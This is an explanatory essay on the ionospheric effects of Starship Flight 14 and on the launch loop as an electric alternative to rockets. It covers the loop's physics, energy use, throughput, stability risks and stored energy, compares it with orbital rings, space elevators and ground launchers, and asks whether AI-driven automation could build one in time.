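Above about 80 km, sunlight knocks electrons loose from atoms and molecules and forms the ionosphere. These electrons delay signals from navigation satellites. In *Ionospheric bow waves during Starship Flight 14*, Vierinen (2026) used this delay to map how the rocket disturbed the ionosphere on 28 September 2026.

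Curved waves spread across North America after launch. As the ship coasted over Brazil with its engines off, it left a V-shaped wake like a boat's. The ship seemed too small to cause this, because its hull is only 9 m wide and air molecules at that height travel about 2 km between collisions. But video showed the ship releasing gas, probably unburned propellant, which moved at nearly 8 km/s and could push on a much larger volume of air.

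Vierinen simulated a release of 10 kg of methane and oxygen a second. The simulated release transferred energy to a region about 11 km across and produced a similar wake over South America, with waves half to three-quarters as strong as those observed. Over North America, where the engines were the main source, the simulated waves were far too weak.

The release rate is a guess, and it is high because it adds up to about 68 t over the nearly two hours simulated, more than twice the reference ship's landing propellant. A slower release would presumably make weaker waves, so the simulation may omit something, such as chemical reactions between the propellant and the ionosphere.

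The waves had a tiny effect on navigation. They changed the number of electrons above each square metre by about 0.03 × 10¹⁶, which changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 5 mm at the main GPS frequency. The ordinary ionosphere changes it by metres. Even if waves from 100 ships overlapped at random, their combined effect would be only about ten times that of one ship, or 5 cm, which would matter to surveyors but not to drivers.

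Engines that burn higher up can have a larger effect, because their exhaust can make a hole in the ionosphere. Water and hydrogen in the exhaust react with charged oxygen atoms, and the products quickly capture electrons. A Falcon 9 launched from California in August 2017 made a hole about 900 km wide, which could have caused GPS distance errors of about a metre. Starship should usually make smaller holes, because on its early test flights it finished its main burn at around 150 km, below the densest part of the ionosphere.

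If a hole lasts an hour or two, a site that launches every 48 minutes could keep one open almost permanently. Hydrogen fuel would make this worse, because nearly all of its exhaust is the two gases that remove electrons. Dual-frequency receivers can measure the delay and correct most of it, so the main risk is to older equipment and to radio systems that bounce signals off the ionosphere.

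## The launch loop: lifting mass without rocket exhaust

Soot, chlorine and engine noise limit how much mass can leave Earth only as long as rockets lift it. Engineers have proposed several ways to reach orbit using electricity instead. *The Launch Loop* (Lofstrom, 1985) works out one of them in detail, a track 2,000 km long and 80 km high that would accelerate 5-tonne vehicles into space.

### How a moving ribbon holds up a track

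A jet of water from a hose arcs through the air without support, and a plate that bends the jet downward is pushed upward. The launch loop replaces the water with an iron ribbon 5 cm wide and 7.6 mm thick, made of short segments with sliding joints. The ribbon runs around a closed circuit of about 5,200 km at 14 km/s. It rises out of the sea at one end, runs along the top of the loop and comes down at the other end, where magnets turn it around.

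The ribbon moves much faster than a satellite would at that height, so on its own it would fly off into space. Magnets in the track pull it down just enough to follow the Earth's curve, and the ribbon pulls the track up with the same force. The mass it can hold up is

supported mass = ribbon mass × ((ribbon speed ÷ orbital speed)² − 1)

Counting the Earth's spin, the eastbound ribbon moves at 14.5 km/s, while a satellite at 80 km would move at 7.9 km/s. This extra speed lets each metre of ribbon, which weighs 3 kg, hold up 7.1 kg of track, cables and electronics. The ribbon carries almost no tension, so ordinary iron is strong enough.

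In the original design, cables lift each vehicle to a station at the western end of the track. (In the current plan on Lofstrom's project page, *Launch loop earth to high orbit launch system*, vehicles would instead climb the sloping ends of the loop, with propellers to counter the wind.) Magnets on the vehicle induce electric currents in the passing ribbon, and the resulting force holds the vehicle up and accelerates it at 3 g. After about six minutes, the vehicle leaves the track at up to 10.5 km/s, nearly enough to escape the Earth. The air at 80 km is so thin that drag takes only about 1.3% of the vehicle's energy. A small rocket engine must then fire near the top of the vehicle's path, or the vehicle would dip back to 80 km on its first orbit.

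### Energy and tonnage

The vehicle takes its energy from the ribbon, and a simple product gives the amount:

energy per kilogram = ribbon speed × speed the vehicle gains

Launching a vehicle at 10.5 km/s takes 147 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, which is the ribbon's speed of 14,000 m/s multiplied by the vehicle's 10,500 m/s. Of that, 55 MJ becomes the vehicle's kinetic energy, and the rest heats the ribbon. A low orbit needs a gain of about 7.5 km/s, which takes 105 MJ per kilogram.

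| Launch method | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Launch loop, to low orbit | 105 MJ of electricity |
| Launch loop, nearly to escape | 147 MJ of electricity |
| Reference rocket, fossil methane | 343 MJ of fuel and 53 MJ of electricity |
| Reference rocket, synthetic methane | nearly 800 MJ of electricity |

The comparison favors the loop because its figures are per kilogram of vehicle, while the rocket's are per kilogram of cargo. Lofstrom doesn't say how much of the 5 t would be cargo. If half were, the loop would use 210 MJ per kilogram of cargo to low orbit, still well below the rocket's figure. The loop also draws about 200 MW to run its magnets and overcome drag, whether or not anything is launching.

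With a 500 MW power plant, the loop could send 48 vehicles a day to low orbit, or 88,000 t a year. With 17 GW it could launch 80 an hour, or 3.5 million t a year, the same mass as 23,000 flights of the reference rocket. It could not launch faster because the ribbon needs time to cool. Each vehicle warms the ribbon beneath it by 84 °C, and iron stops responding properly to magnets at about 730 °C. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021) gives a higher figure of about 5 million t a year for a launch loop.

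Matching a million rocket launches a year would take 43 loops at Lofstrom's rate, or 86 if only half of each vehicle is cargo. The 43 loops would use 730 GW, about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates. This is a capacity limit, which builders could raise by adding loops and power plants.

The loop is badly placed for SpaceX's million data-centre satellites, however. It lies on the equator and launches due east, while those satellites need orbits tilted by 30 degrees or passing near the poles. Tilting a low equatorial orbit by 30 degrees takes nearly 4 km/s, so about two-thirds of the vehicle's mass would have to be propellant. High equatorial orbits suit the loop better and are in sunlight most of the time. The project page lists data centres in orbit as a reason for building a loop. A vehicle would still need about a third of its mass in propellant to stay in an orbit as high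 as 36,000 km.

### Keeping the ribbon under control

Magnets attract iron more strongly as it gets closer, so any error in the ribbon's position grows. The problem is worst at the ends of the loop, where the ribbon turns around 1 mm from the magnets while accelerating at 1,430 g. An error there doubles every 180 microseconds, during which the ribbon travels 2.5 m. Lofstrom proposes 150,000 controllers, each a metre long, which measure the ribbon's position and adjust the magnets 340,000 times a second.

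Sun (2026) argues in *Shepherded Gyroscopic Mass Streams* that one failed controller could start oscillations that keep growing, and that a break would then spread along the whole ribbon. Lofstrom, by contrast, calculates that the working magnets could correct the error even if the previous 4 m of magnets had stuck on, but nobody has tested this. Sun proposes replacing the ribbon with a stream of separate spinning balls, so that losing one would not bring down the rest. But the balls would have to fly far above low orbit, so they could not replace rockets for the trip up from the ground.

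At full speed the ribbon holds 1.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, as much as 360,000 t of TNT. That is nearly 30 times the energy in the reference rocket's methane, although it is spread along the ribbon at about 70 kg of TNT per metre. Lofstrom expects the loop to fail catastrophically from time to time. The design therefore places it in open ocean far from land, with parachutes on the track and spares for everything that could fall.

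A vacuum sheath keeps air away from the ribbon. The National Space Society's *Launch Loop* says a large hole in the sheath would cause "a spectacular display of fireworks", and also lists wind, lightning and icing as hazards. The damage from a hole depends on its altitude. Lofstrom calculates that a 20 cm² hole at 80 km would add 40 MW of drag and warm the ribbon by less than 2 °C. Near sea level, the incoming air would be tens of thousands of times as dense.

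### Rings, elevators and launchers on the ground

An orbital ring would be a launch loop that goes all the way around the planet. *Orbital Ring Systems and Jacob's Ladders* (Birch, 1982) describes a massive ring 300 to 600 km up, with platforms that float magnetically on it and stay above fixed points on the ground. Vehicles would climb cables to the platforms and then accelerate along the ring. A 300 km Kevlar cable and its load would together weigh about 3.5 times as much as the load alone. With a steel cable, they would weigh 61,000 times as much.

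The main obstacle is getting the ring into orbit. The National Space Society's *Orbital Ring* gives a minimum mass of 10⁸ t (printed as "108 tons", evidently because the superscript was lost), which would take about 670,000 flights of the reference rocket to lift. A proposed starter ring of 180,000 t would need 1,200 flights and could then lift the material to enlarge itself a thousandfold. Birch acknowledged the problem and suggested a partial ring with both ends on the ground, which would need no rockets and closely resembles the launch loop.

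The two sources also disagree about safety. The National Space Society warns that a malfunctioning train could destroy the ring, but Birch calculates that a platform whose motors failed would take about a month to drift seriously out of position, leaving time for repairs.

*Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* estimates that an orbital ring could lift 40 billion tonnes a year, 270 times what a million rocket launches would lift. Even with no losses, putting that much into low orbit each year would take about 41 terawatts, twice the rate at which humanity now uses energy.

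A space elevator is a single cable reaching from the ground to beyond 36,000 km, the altitude where an orbit takes a day. The obstacle is making the cable strong enough. Birch compares the climb to 4,900 km under full surface gravity, while a uniform cable of fine steel snaps under its own weight at about 25 km. Laboratories have made tiny samples of materials that might be strong enough, but no factory makes them in bulk. ISEC's *Leverage Dual Space Access Architecture* (2023), from a group that promotes space elevators, claims they could lift 30,000 t in the first year of operation. Lofstrom's *Loop Technology for the Space Elevator* suggests raising throughput with a fast-moving belt that would carry cargo at 250 metres per second through the lower part of the climb, where gravity is strongest.

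Every satellite below 36,000 km also eventually crosses the elevator's path. The Space Review reports a model in which 52 pieces of debris at least 10 cm across pass within a kilometre of the cable each month. By simple geometry, a million data-centre satellites would pass that close more than 1,000 times a day, so they would constantly have to dodge the cable.

An electromagnetic launcher on the ground is a magnetic train in a long vacuum tube that ends on a mountain. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* gives a throughput of 150,000 t a year, equal to the lowest reference rate. But on a mountain 6 km high, the vehicle would leave the tube at orbital speed and hit air about 35,000 times as dense as the air at 80 km. The pressure on its nose would be around 200 times normal air pressure, and the heating would be severe. Reaching 8 km/s on a 100 km track also takes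 33 g, so builders would have to fold and brace a satellite's solar panels very firmly.

| System | Claimed tonnes a year | Equivalent flights of the reference rocket | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space elevator | 30,000 (first year) | 200 | No bulk material is strong enough |
| Ground-based launcher | 150,000 | 1,000 | Drag and heating at the exit |
| Launch loop | 3.5 to 5 million | 23,000 to 33,000 | Unstable ribbon with enormous stored energy |
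| Orbital ring | 40 billion | 270 million | Needs about 100 million t in orbit |

### Whether AI could build one in time

A launch loop is a more plausible project for an automated economy than its length suggests. The ribbon needs 15,600 t of iron, about as much as two Eiffel Towers, and Lofstrom's design uses only materials that companies already sell. Controlling the end magnets takes 150 billion calculations a second, which was a great deal in 1985 but is a small fraction of what one AI chip can do now. AI could simulate millions of faults before construction began, and robots could make the 2.6 million ribbon segments.

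One launch loop at full power could replace 12,000 to 23,000 rocket launches a year. If methane engines are as sooty as NASA assumed, rockets would reach the soot ceilings at 1,100 to 11,000 launches a year.

Nobody has tried any of this at scale, which weakens the argument. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* proposes building reusable rockets first, then a launch loop and then an orbital ring, but notes that no non-rocket system has been attempted. Lofstrom's original paper concedes that the loop may prove impractical because of instability, expense or politics.

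Even a much smaller step, storing electricity in ground-level rings of fast-moving iron, is still at the design stage. In *Energy Storage method (2, try again)*, Lofstrom (2026), who proposed the idea, asked an online discussion group for help designing fail-safes. A ring described in one reply would have a radius of 800 m and contain 15 t of iron moving at 2.3 km/s. The iron would push outward with a force equal to the weight of 10,000 t, yet the ring would store less than 1/37,000 of the energy in a launch loop.

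AI could speed up the design, but simulations cover only the faults that their builders include, so engineers would eventually have to test a full-size loop. Lofstrom estimates that a loop floating on the sea would take 60 days to reach full speed on 300 MW, and another 10 days to rise to 80 km. With a gigawatt of power, it would reach full speed in about 17 days. Ten attempts would then take nine months, even if nothing broke.

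If launches doubled every year, a loop that took ten years to perfect would miss the whole rise from 10,000 to a million launches. It could still be valuable afterwards. For example, if soot had capped the number of rockets, loops would let tonnage rise again.

### What would still come down

A launch loop would not need the long airspace closures that rocket launches require, though its sloping ends and anchor cables would permanently close a stretch of tropical ocean. It would not prevent pollution from satellites burning up. If half of the 3.5 million t a loop launched each year were satellites that eventually burned up, they would leave about 900,000 t of alumina a year, 50 times the amount that caused no appreciable ozone loss in simulations. Satellites in high equatorial orbits would not fall on their own, but dead ones would accumulate there unless operators removed them.

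Satellites burning up in the atmosphere would also keep producing nitrogen oxides, and reusable loop vehicles would add more when they re-enter. If each vehicle weighed as much as its cargo, it would produce slightly more nitrogen oxides per tonne delivered than Starship's upper stage.

Falling satellites could damage the loop. Lofstrom estimates that debris would hit the track about once for every 20,000 t of bolt-sized pieces that fell past it. If a tenth of the satellite mass from 10,000 rocket launches a year fell to an altitude of 80 km as bolt-sized pieces, the debris would hit the track seven or eight times a year, and any hit could break it.

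An orbital ring could in principle avoid burning up old satellites in the atmosphere. It could slow them magnetically along its track, recover some of their energy as electricity, and lower them to the ground on cables. A space elevator could also carry satellites down, but a launch loop only sends vehicles up.
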